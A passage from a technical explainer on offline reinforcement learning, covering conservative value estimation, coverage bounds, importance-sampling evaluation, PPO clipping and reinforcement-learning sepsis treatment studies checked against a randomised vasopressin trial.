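Kumar and colleagues proved that a closely related penalty makes the estimate of a policy's value a lower bound on its true value in every recorded state, if α is large enough. For exact targets, the estimate is below the true value by α times the discounted sum, over the states that follow, of

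$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\Big]$$

where π_β is the behaviour policy. This is zero for a policy that copies the data. For a policy that always takes one action, it is 1 if the data contains that action half the time and 99 if the data contains it 1% of the time. More data reduces the α that the bound requires.

The bound applies to the policy's average value in a state, so the estimated value of a single common action can still be too high. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that every action appears in every recorded state, so it doesn't cover the unseen dose.

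### Never asking about unseen actions

IQL (implicit Q-learning), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), avoids the question altogether. It trains a separate state value V on recorded actions only, and uses V in the critic's target:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

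The *expectile* τ weights each error by τ if the action is worth more than V and by 1 − τ if it is worth less. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average of the recorded actions' values. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest of those values.

In the hospital example, V is 1 + τ. The typical setting of τ = 0.7 gives V = 1.7 and a first-day target of 1.53, which is a little low but far better than 4.5. If only one patient in ten had received 2 units, V would be 1.21 at τ = 0.7 and 1.5 at τ = 0.9. Raising τ gives rare good actions more influence, but it also makes V reflect more of the critic's overestimates.

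IQL then trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. As *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes it, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

With β = 3, a record of 2 units gets about 20 times as much weight as a record of 1 unit. IQL's caution is a drawback when the best action is just outside the data. If 3 units were the best dose, TD3+BC could move slightly towards it, but nothing in IQL's training would favour it.

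### Benchmark results

The usual benchmark is D4RL, a public set of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Fujimoto and Gu compared methods on 15 of its datasets, from three simulated robots. Averaged over the robots, the scores were:

| Source of the data | Behaviour cloning | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Half-trained policy | 26 | 46 | 74 |
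| Replay buffer of a half-trained agent | 21 | 29 | 33 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | 56 | 69 | 104 |
| Expert | 91 | 99 | 108 |

Offline learning outperformed imitation by the most when the data was mediocre or mixed. Imitation did almost as well with expert data, and no method performed well with random data. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took over four hours. CQL's official code scored lower in this comparison than in the original CQL paper.

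The performance of all the offline-trained policies varied much more from episode to episode than that of policies trained online, so a policy with a good average score could still do very badly in some episodes. Their scores also depended on exactly when training stopped.

Results also depend heavily on how strongly the method pulls the policy towards the data. Choi, Cho and Hong varied this strength on nine D4RL tasks. TD3+BC averaged 67 with strong to moderate pulls, 42 with weaker ones and 19 with the weakest. They then trained four actors in sequence, keeping the first near the data and each later one near its predecessor, and used only the last to act. With the same total allowance for moving away from the data, this method scored 69, 80 and 41 respectively.

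A chain that tied every later actor to the first one did about as well on average, so moving the reference point may not help. The benefit may also come from basing the critic's targets on the first actor, which stays closer to the recorded actions than TD3+BC's actor does. Choi and colleagues didn't test whether this makes the critic more accurate. A wider range of workable settings is valuable offline because an engineer without a simulator can't run ten versions of a policy and keep the best.

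Continuing to train an agent online after the offline phase often makes it worse at first, and *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) found that more offline data doesn't necessarily prevent the drop. Its method trains the critic so that its values rise towards actions that are more likely in the successful part of the data, as they do in a fully trained SAC agent. In all six D4RL tasks tested, the agent moved to online training without a drop. In four of them, its shortfall in reward during online training, relative to an optimal policy, was 34–58% smaller than that of the best alternative.

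### Measuring what the data doesn't show

An agent could take more risks where its estimates are reliable if it knew where those were. A common approach is to use the disagreement between critics, as CAL does for costs. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use two critics and compute a lower bound:

$$Q_{\text{low}} = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \beta\,\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

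With β = 1, the value used in the experiments, the lower bound is exactly the lower of the two estimates, which TD3 already uses. The new step is to shift the next action slightly in the direction that raises this bound before computing a target. The paper reports that this improved TD3+BC and another offline method on D4RL.

Taking the lowest estimate for each action separately can be too cautious. Suppose one critic estimates the values of two actions as 0 and 10, and another estimates them as 10 and 0. The lowest estimate for each action is 0, so a policy that chooses between them with equal probability also gets a value of 0, even though its value is 5 under either critic. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the worst case among sets of action values that are plausible together.

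A large dataset can still have large gaps. If a cautious operator always replaces machines early, the log contains no data on how worn machines perform, no matter how many years it covers.

As with CAL's cost critics, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Fujimoto and colleagues trained ensembles of four and ten critics on expert data and trained the policy to choose the actions on which the critics agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still chose actions unlike the expert's.

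### Coverage and its limits

The theory measures coverage by comparing two frequencies. Let d_π(s,a) be the share of time that policy π would spend taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ(s,a) be that pair's share of the data. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio between them:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error with which the critic satisfies the Bellman equation on the data, its error about the policy's overall value is at most

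$$\frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}\;\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. If the data matches the policy exactly, C is 1 and the error is at most 1. If the policy chooses an action half the time but that action makes up only 0.5% of the data, C is at least 100 and the limit on the error rises to at least 10. If the action never appears in the data, C is infinite and the formula puts no limit on the error.

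Good coverage does not guarantee that a policy can be evaluated with a practical amount of data. In *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020), Wang, Foster and Kakade assumed that every policy's value is exactly a weighted sum of d known features, and that the data covers all directions of those features as evenly as possible. They proved that even then, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H records in the worst case to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, where H is the number of steps in the task. With 10 features and 20 steps, (d/2)^H is about 95 trillion.

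The reason is that errors can grow at every step back from the end of the task. In the two-state example, the next state's estimate was twice the current one's. If the error doubles at each of 20 steps, it becomes about a million times larger. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so offsetting that growth takes about a trillion times as much data.

Covering every state and action is a stronger condition than covering the features, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) that even if C is small for every policy and the learner's candidate functions include the correct one, the number of records needed can grow as a power of the number of states. If a robot's states are camera images, the number of states is practically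 unlimited.

These are worst cases, and many real tasks are easier. The guarantees for standard methods also require that the network can represent the result of a Bellman update to any of its own estimates. Engineers usually cannot check whether this holds.

### What pessimism guarantees

A learner that simply picks the policy with the highest estimate needs good coverage of every policy it might pick, because an error about any one of them could mislead it. Pessimism weakens this requirement. Suppose the learner has an estimate Ĵ of each policy's return J, and a margin b that the error never exceeds. It picks the policy π̂ with the highest value of Ĵ − b. For any other policy π*,

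$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - b(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - b(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2\,b(\pi^*)$$

The final bound depends only on the margin of π*. If the data covers one good policy well, the learner finds a policy almost as good, however poorly the data covers the others. For example, it would choose a policy with an estimated return of 10 ± 1 over one with 14 ± 8, because it compares their worst cases, which are 9 and 6. Jin, Yang and Wang used this argument to prove guarantees for a specific algorithm in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020).

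The argument requires margins at least as large as the error. With neural networks, the penalties in CQL and the disagreement between critics are only substitutes for such margins. Pessimistic methods also can't find a good policy that the data doesn't cover.

### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

Pessimism can also hide mistakes in the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained offline agents with deliberately wrong rewards. On many benchmark datasets, the agents still learned safe policies that performed well, even when every reward was zero or had the opposite sign.

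The explanation depends on both pessimism and the way people collect data. If all rewards are zero, a pessimistic learner values all policies that stay within the data equally and gives a lower value to any that leave it. It therefore learns to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible. If a walking robot's data consists mostly of long episodes in which it stays upright, the robot learns not to fall over. Li, Misra and colleagues call this incentive a *survival instinct*.

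In offline training, engineers can shape an agent's behaviour by choosing what goes into the data. This is useful, but it also means that good behaviour after training is weak evidence that the reward is right. Suppose a team reverses the sign of a speed reward by mistake and the robot walks well anyway. The error might show only later, when the team adds more varied data or continues training online, and the agent has more freedom to pursue the reward it was given. One simple check is to train another agent with every reward set to zero. If it does about as well, the data is producing the behaviour, and the first agent's performance is little evidence that the reward is right.

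### Trusting whoever wrote the data

Offline methods avoid actions that have few records, but this protection depends on the records being accurate. Someone who can add or change records can make a harmful action look both familiar and successful. The agent can't detect the tampering by trying the action during training.

In *BAFFLE* (2022), Gong, Yang and colleagues tested nine offline algorithms on three robot control tasks and one driving task. They tampered with 10% of the data so that agents would misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in their observations. The agents performed well in tests without the trigger, but when it was present their scores fell by 47–65% on average, depending on the task. None of the nine algorithms was immune, and further training on clean data did not remove the effect.

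Some defences limit how much any one record can influence the agent. *COPA* (2022) splits the recorded episodes into groups and trains a separate policy on each, so each episode affects only one policy. The policies then vote on every action. If 40 of 50 policies vote for braking and 10 for accelerating, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 15 episodes to stop braking from winning. However, each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the data. The 15-episode minimum also applies only to that decision, and changing an earlier one could put the agent in a different situation.

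An engineer also rarely knows how many records are bad. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when the data has gaps in coverage, no algorithm can adapt to an unknown share of corrupted records. Making an offline policy safe therefore includes controlling who can write to the dataset and recording where each episode came from.

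## Reweighting old data and testing a policy before it runs

Even a pessimistic method can produce a bad policy, so engineers need to estimate how well a policy will do before they use it. They can estimate this from old records if they weight each record by how likely the new policy is to make the same choice, relative to the old policy.

### Weights for one decision

Suppose doctors gave 1 unit of a drug to 80% of patients and 2 units to the other 20%, and the outcomes were worth 1 and 2 points respectively. The average outcome in the records is 1.2 points. A new policy would give 2 units to 90% of patients and 1 unit to the rest, so its true average is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 1.9 points.

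With π_β as the doctors' policy, the importance weight of a record is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

Records of 2 units get a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and records of 1 unit get 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The weighted average is 0.8 · 0.125 · 1 + 0.2 · 4.5 · 2 = 1.9, which is correct. This works for any quantity X that depends on the action, because the doctors' probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}\,X(a) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,X(a)$$

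This requires coverage: if nobody received 5 units, there is no record to reweight.

The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for any particular sample. If three patients out of ten happened to receive 2 units, the estimate would be (7 · 0.125 · 1 + 3 · 4.5 · 2) / 10 = 2.79, although no patient can score more than 2.

### Twenty decisions in a row

For a whole episode, the weight is the product of the weights of its steps:

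$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

The probability of an episode also depends on how the environment responds, but those terms are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The method therefore needs only both policies' action probabilities, not a model of the environment.

Multiplying the probability ratios from every step can make the weights of long records extreme. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one takes half the time, a 20-step record has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching the new policy. A matching record gets a weight of about a million, and every other record gets 0. Suppose the new policy's true return is 1 and the log has 10,000 records. About 99% of such logs contain no match and give an estimate of 0. Nearly all the rest contain one match and give an estimate of about 105. The average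 over all possible logs is exactly 1, but the estimate from any single log is far from 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 100 million records.

A common measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all the weights are equal. For the ten patients above, it is 3.4, because three of them have nearly all the weight.

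Small differences between policies also add up over many steps. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step and the new one uses a 60/40 split, 10,000 records of 20 steps are about as informative as 4,600 records from the new policy. With 200 steps per record, they are about as informative as 4. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the number of steps.

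### Shortening the product

*Per-decision* importance sampling shortens the product by weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions can't have affected it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this can make the variance larger. Suppose every episode has a reward of +1 followed by a reward of −1. The return is always 0, so weighting the whole return gives exactly 0 every time. Per-decision weighting gives ρ₁ − ρ₁ρ₂, which is 0 only on average. The paper also derives conditions under which the shorter products reduce variance, in some cases from exponential to polynomial growth.

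Another way is to drop the weights of decisions that don't affect the return, which is the idea behind the 2022 method. If only 3 of the 20 decisions matter, the weight of a matching record falls from about a million to 8.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the product. It weights each step by the ratio of how often the new policy visits that state and takes that action to how often the old policy does. If all 20 steps take place in the same state, a step with the new policy's action has a weight of 2, however long the episode is. Nobody knows how often the new policy would visit each state, so the learner has to estimate these ratios from the old policy's data as well.

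### Truncated weights in Retrace and V-trace

Algorithms that learn from multi-step returns face the same products. Retrace, from *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2016), caps each factor at 1. As *The Reactor* (2017) writes the update, the estimate for an action moves in the direction of

$$\Delta Q(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,(c_{t+1}\cdots c_k)\,\delta_k, \qquad c_k = \lambda\min\Big(1,\frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_\beta(a_k|s_k)}\Big)$$

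$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma\sum_b \pi(b|s_{k+1})\,Q(s_{k+1},b) - Q(s_k,a_k)$$

Each δ is the temporal-difference error of one later step, and the factors c (the *traces*) determine how much of it reaches the earlier action. Other algorithms use the same sum with different factors. With λ = 1, the product of 20 factors would be:

| Factor for each step | Both policies take each recorded action half the time | New policy always takes it, old policy half the time | New policy never takes one of the recorded actions |
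|---|---|---|---|
| Full importance weight | 1 | About 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Constant λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λπ(a\|s), as in Tree Backup | About 0.000001 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrace | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A constant factor includes errors from actions the new policy would never take, and the estimates may not converge if the policies differ too much. Tree Backup is safe with any data but discards most of a long return even when the two policies are identical. Retrace converges for any pair of policies, at least when the values are stored in a table, and uses the full return when the data is on-policy.

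The cap doesn't change the values that Retrace converges to. It makes each update rely less on recorded rewards and more on the current estimates, so errors in those estimates take longer to disappear. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021), the cap removes an exponentially large factor from the variance, but each update moves the estimates a smaller distance towards the correct values.

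Capping each step's weight separately can also discard too much. If one step has a weight of 0.5 and the next has a weight of 2, their product is 1, but Retrace caps the 2 at 1 and gets 0.5. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that a trace can never recover from such a cut. It proves convergence for methods whose factors depend on the whole history, including ones that cap the product instead of the individual weights.

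V-trace uses similar weights to learn state values. It comes from *IMPALA* (2018), a system in which many actors play with slightly outdated copies of a policy while a central learner updates it. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an actor's copy falls behind because the learner keeps updating on other actors' data. The target is

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t}\,(c_t\cdots c_{k-1})\,\rho_k\,\big[r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big]$$

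with ρ = min(ρ̄, π/π_β) and c = min(c̄, π/π_β). The cap c̄ affects only how fast the learner converges. The cap ρ̄ changes the answer, because V-trace then estimates the value of a policy somewhere between the new one and the old one, with probabilities proportional to min(ρ̄π_β, π).

In the hospital example, ρ̄ = 1 gives 0.1 for 1 unit and 0.2 for 2 units before normalisation. V-trace therefore evaluates a policy that gives 2 units to two thirds of patients, and it settles at 1.67 instead of 1.9. A cap of 4.5 or more would remove the bias, because no weight exceeds 4.5. A cap of 0.1 would give 1.2, the doctors' own average. *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees* (2021) also notes that, as ρ̄ approaches zero, V-trace estimates the value of the policy that collected the data.

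This bias is small when the two policies are close, as they are in IMPALA. The IMPALA paper compared V-trace, with both caps at 1, to three alternatives on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. V-trace performed best on three of the tasks. A simpler method that corrects the actor's update but not the value estimates did about as well. Adding a replay buffer made the data more off-policy and increased V-trace's lead over this method on four of the five tasks. Methods without importance weights did much worse.

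### PPO's clipped ratio

PPO clips the ratio ρ as part of its objective. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where A is the action's advantage and ε is usually 0.2. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, the update raises it to 0.6 and then has no reason to go further, because the clipped term stops growing. If the advantage is negative, the incentive ends at 0.4. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. Should a good action's probability drop to 0.3, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pushes it back up.

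Clipping accepts two kinds of bias. It ignores what a record could still teach once the ratio is outside the range, so a rare good action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 per batch. And the ratio corrects for the choice of action but not for the states: a changed policy will reach different states, which the batch doesn't represent. (With language models, engineers can compute the ratio for each token or for a whole answer.)

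The theory behind PPO says how much the second omission can cost. Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015, in the paper that introduced trust region policy optimisation, that a new policy π' satisfies

$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; J(\pi) + \sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a) \;-\; \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

J is the expected return, d_π(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the old policy, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. D is the largest distance between the two policies in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If the middle term is at least zero, so the new actions look no worse than the old ones in the old policy's states, the new policy's expected return can be lower than the old policy's by at most the last term. That term grows with the square of D because the estimate is wrong only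 when the agent reaches a state the old policy wouldn't have reached and then acts differently there.

With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, the last term is 39,600 · D². Moving one percentage point of probability between actions can then lower the return by at most about 4, which is a useful limit if rewards are between 0 and 1, since the largest possible return is 100. But PPO's usual setting, which clips ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, allows D to reach 0.1. The bound then permits a loss of 396, which is more than the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. PPO also doesn't enforce that range, because updates for other records can push a ratio beyond it. The evidence that PPO is stable in practice comes more from experience than from the theorem.

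### Estimating a return from logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from logs alone. All the common methods need coverage, also called overlap. Methods that use weights also need the old policy's probabilities of choosing the logged actions. Software can record these when it acts, but doctors don't record how likely they were to choose a treatment, so researchers have to estimate the probabilities with another model.

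The hardest condition is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose a drug has no effect. Half the patients are mildly ill and 90% of them survive, while the other half are severely ill and 50% survive. Doctors can see how ill each patient is but don't record it. They give the drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones. Survival is then 58% with the drug and 82% without it. From these records, every method below would wrongly estimate that never giving the drug saves lives, although survival would be 70% under any policy. More records of the same kind would make this estimate look more precise without correcting it.

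Logs from software usually avoid this problem, because the program can respond only to its inputs, and engineers can store all of them.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat J = \frac{\sum_i W_i\,G_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

For the ten patients above, this gives 1.94 instead of 2.79. The estimate always lies between the worst and best recorded returns, but it is biased in small samples and can look far more certain than it is. If only one record out of a million matches the new policy, that patient's outcome becomes the estimate, with no sign of how much the estimate might vary.

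*Fitted Q evaluation* uses no weights. It trains a critic on the logged transitions, with the new policy's choices in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b|s')\,Q(s',b)$$

This is the Expected Sarsa target, applied to a fixed policy and a fixed dataset. After many rounds, the estimate is the critic's average value for the new policy's actions in the starting states. The method doesn't need the doctors' probabilities, and its variance doesn't explode over long episodes. However, it has every problem of learning values offline, including wrong value estimates for doses that nobody received. If an engineer evaluates a policy with the same kind of critic that trained it, the evaluation may repeat the training critic's errors.

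*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two. They start from a critic's prediction and use weighted records to correct it. Working backwards from the end of an episode, they compute

$$\hat V_t = \sum_b \pi(b|s_t)\,Q(s_t,b) + \rho_t\,\big[r_t + \gamma\,\hat V_{t+1} - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Suppose the critic in the hospital example correctly values 1 unit at 1 point but overvalues 2 units at 3 points. It predicts 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 3 = 2.8 for the new policy. The records of 2 units make up 20% of the data, have a weight of 4.5, and are each 1 point below the critic's value of 3. The correction is therefore 0.2 · 4.5 · (−1) = −0.9, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 1.9. If the critic is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average zero and the estimate is still right. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be right. It doesn't help if both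 are wrong, or if a hidden cause distorts both. In long episodes the weights still multiply, so the variance stays low only if the critic is accurate.

A cautious engineer may want a *high-confidence lower bound*, a number that the true return exceeds with, say, 95% probability. If every weighted return is between 0 and b, one such bound is

$$\hat J - b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

where Ĵ is the ordinary importance sampling estimate. In the hospital example, b is 4.5 · 2 = 9. With 1,000 records and an estimate of 1.9, the bound is 1.55, which is comfortably above the doctors' 1.2. With 100 records it is 0.80, so the data can't rule out that the new policy is worse. In the 20-step example with returns of at most 1, the margin for 10,000 records would be about 12,800.

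Thomas and colleagues derived tighter bounds in 2015 by capping the largest weights. If no return is negative, a cap can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound computed from it is still valid. But all such bounds account only for chance in how the records were drawn, not for hidden causes or badly estimated probabilities. They also fail if an engineer tests hundreds of policies and keeps the one with the best bound.

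### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has been a popular test case. In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after intravenous fluids, so doctors add *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, notes that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated. It describes the AI Clinician, from Imperial College London, as a proof of concept that recommends treatment for such patients.

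Komorowski and colleagues published the system in 2018. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston, dividing each record into four-hour blocks and assigning each block to one of 750 states. In each state, the system recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Weighted importance sampling estimated a higher value for its policy than for the doctors', and in a separate database, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations.

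Such a match is weak evidence because patients who are easy to treat may both survive more often and receive the doses that any policy would recommend. Complete matches are also rare. A three-day record has 18 blocks, so if doctors chose the recommended combination half the time, only one patient in about 262,000 would match throughout. The training data has about one-fifteenth that many patients.

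In their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, Gottesman and colleagues urged readers of such studies to ask whether the learner had access to everything that influenced the doctors, and how large the effective sample was. They also wanted researchers to check whether the recommendations make clinical sense. Jeter and colleagues did this for the AI Clinician the same year by looking at individual patients instead of averages. They objected to treatment courses that doctors would find hard to justify, such as withholding vasopressors while a patient's blood pressure was low. Four-hour blocks may contribute to this kind of mistake, because a sudden drop in pressure and the doctor's response can fall within the same block.

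Later safety checks were more limited. In 2022, Festor and colleagues, a group that included the system's developers, defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and counted how often the recommendations matched them. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors for three of the four hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth. Retraining it with penalties for these hazards reduced its hazardous decisions further. This check needs no weights or overlap because it only examines what the policy would recommend in recorded situations. But it finds only the listed hazards and doesn't measure whether patients would live longer.

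Doctors would also still choose the treatment after seeing the AI Clinician's recommendation. In the prescribing study, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses for 24 patient cases, and the system's suggestions significantly changed their choices. The policy carried out in practice would therefore be a mixture of the system's choices and the doctors', and none of the evaluations above estimated the value of that mixture.

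Other studies have reported large gains from records alone. *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* estimated that a policy trained on 16,744 admissions would raise survival by up to 10.03%. It also reported that the policy used vasopressors quite differently from doctors. The further a policy departs from the doctors' practice, the fewer records support its estimate, so the largest estimated gains often have the least evidence. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement*, wrote that evaluating learned treatments was still a severe problem for the field.

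### When to start vasopressin

A narrower question yields better data. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with two options each hour, to start vasopressin or to wait. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and validated it externally on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function and other short-term measures.

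The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, compared with the doctors' 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. Weighted importance sampling estimated its reward to be 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In a smaller group of 628 held-out patients from the California hospitals, the estimated difference was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129.

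Overlap was limited even with only two options. For 2,362 patients, the rule recommended vasopressin at some point and the doctors also gave it, but the hour matched in only 338 cases. Including the patients for whom vasopressin was neither recommended nor given, these counts imply that the rule and the doctors agreed throughout for roughly 8% of the external patients.

A second analysis compared single hours instead of whole records. Hours in which the doctors' action matched the rule were associated with lower odds of death in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) after adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain this association, an unrecorded factor would have to raise both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by more than 45%. They also checked outcomes that the treatment shouldn't affect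 and found no association.

Those checks are more thorough than in most such studies, but 45% isn't a high threshold in intensive care. For example, the records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. The link with mortality also depended on modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour blocks, with equal weights on the parts of the reward, or with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, called for caution because the benefit in OVISS was larger than pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs would suggest. In those trials, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, a critical-care physician said the study didn't show that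 reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than doctors do.

*Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, another study that used hospital records, arranged the data to imitate a randomised trial and also concluded that patients benefited from early vasopressin. The agreement between the two studies only modestly supports starting early, because both would be wrong in the same way if doctors tend to start early in patients with better prospects for reasons they don't record.

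### The trial

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of VASSPR, a randomised trial whose results came out in October 2026. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two strategies, in random order. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. Doctors could depart from the strategy for any patient, but the analysis kept every patient in the assigned group.

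Among 3,959 adults, the early strategy didn't improve survival, shorten hospital stays or help recovery, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026). The early group had slightly more cases of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, but this had no significant effect on the outcomes that matter to patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes.

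VASSPR tested two fixed thresholds, not the OVISS rule, which also uses organ function, lactate and time since the onset of shock. A rule that picks the right patients for an early start could help even if starting early in everyone doesn't. Doctors' freedom to deviate would also have made the two groups more alike. Still, the trial weakens the case for the rule, which differed from normal practice mainly in using vasopressin earlier and much more often. If the odds ratio of 0.81 applied to all patients, it would lower a mortality of 33% to about 28.5%, a drop of 4.5 points. Peltan and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 5.4 points with 2,050 patients. With nearly twice as many patients, it could probably have detected a difference of about 4 points.

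No randomised trial of the OVISS rule itself or of the AI Clinician appears to have reported results by early December 2026. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* says that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings. Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that compares early vasopressin with standard care and was still recruiting in March 2026.

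### Running the policy instead

VASSPR is an example of on-policy evaluation, which means running a policy and averaging the results. This needs no importance weights, critic or estimate of what doctors would have done. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, however many decisions each treatment involves. Random assignment also evens out hidden differences between patients. Because doctors could overrule the strategy, the trial measured the effect of a hospital adopting it, rather than the effect of everyone following it perfectly.

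The drawback is that patients have to receive the treatment before anyone knows whether it is good. VASSPR limited this risk by testing two strategies within normal practice and having an independent board review safety every six months. Testing a policy far outside normal practice this way would be harder to justify, and off-policy estimates are also least reliable for such policies.

Randomised data are also well suited to evaluating other policies. Each VASSPR patient had about a 50% chance of either strategy. Suppose a rule starts vasopressin early in patients under 60 and late in everyone else. It would agree with the assigned strategy for about half the patients, and each of them would have a weight of 2. The effective sample would be nearly 2,000, with known probabilities and no hidden causes of the assignment. Engineers can get the same advantage in a software system by having it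 occasionally choose at random between acceptable actions and record the probability each time.

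## Stale data in language model training

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses methods designed for on-policy data, because fresh answers are easy to generate. But the answers in a training batch usually come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, and even this small difference can ruin a run.

### The GRPO loop

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next *token* (a word or part of one). The environment only appends the token to the text. The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one.

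GRPO repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The learner turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each one with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The learner makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, using PPO's clipped ratio for each token.

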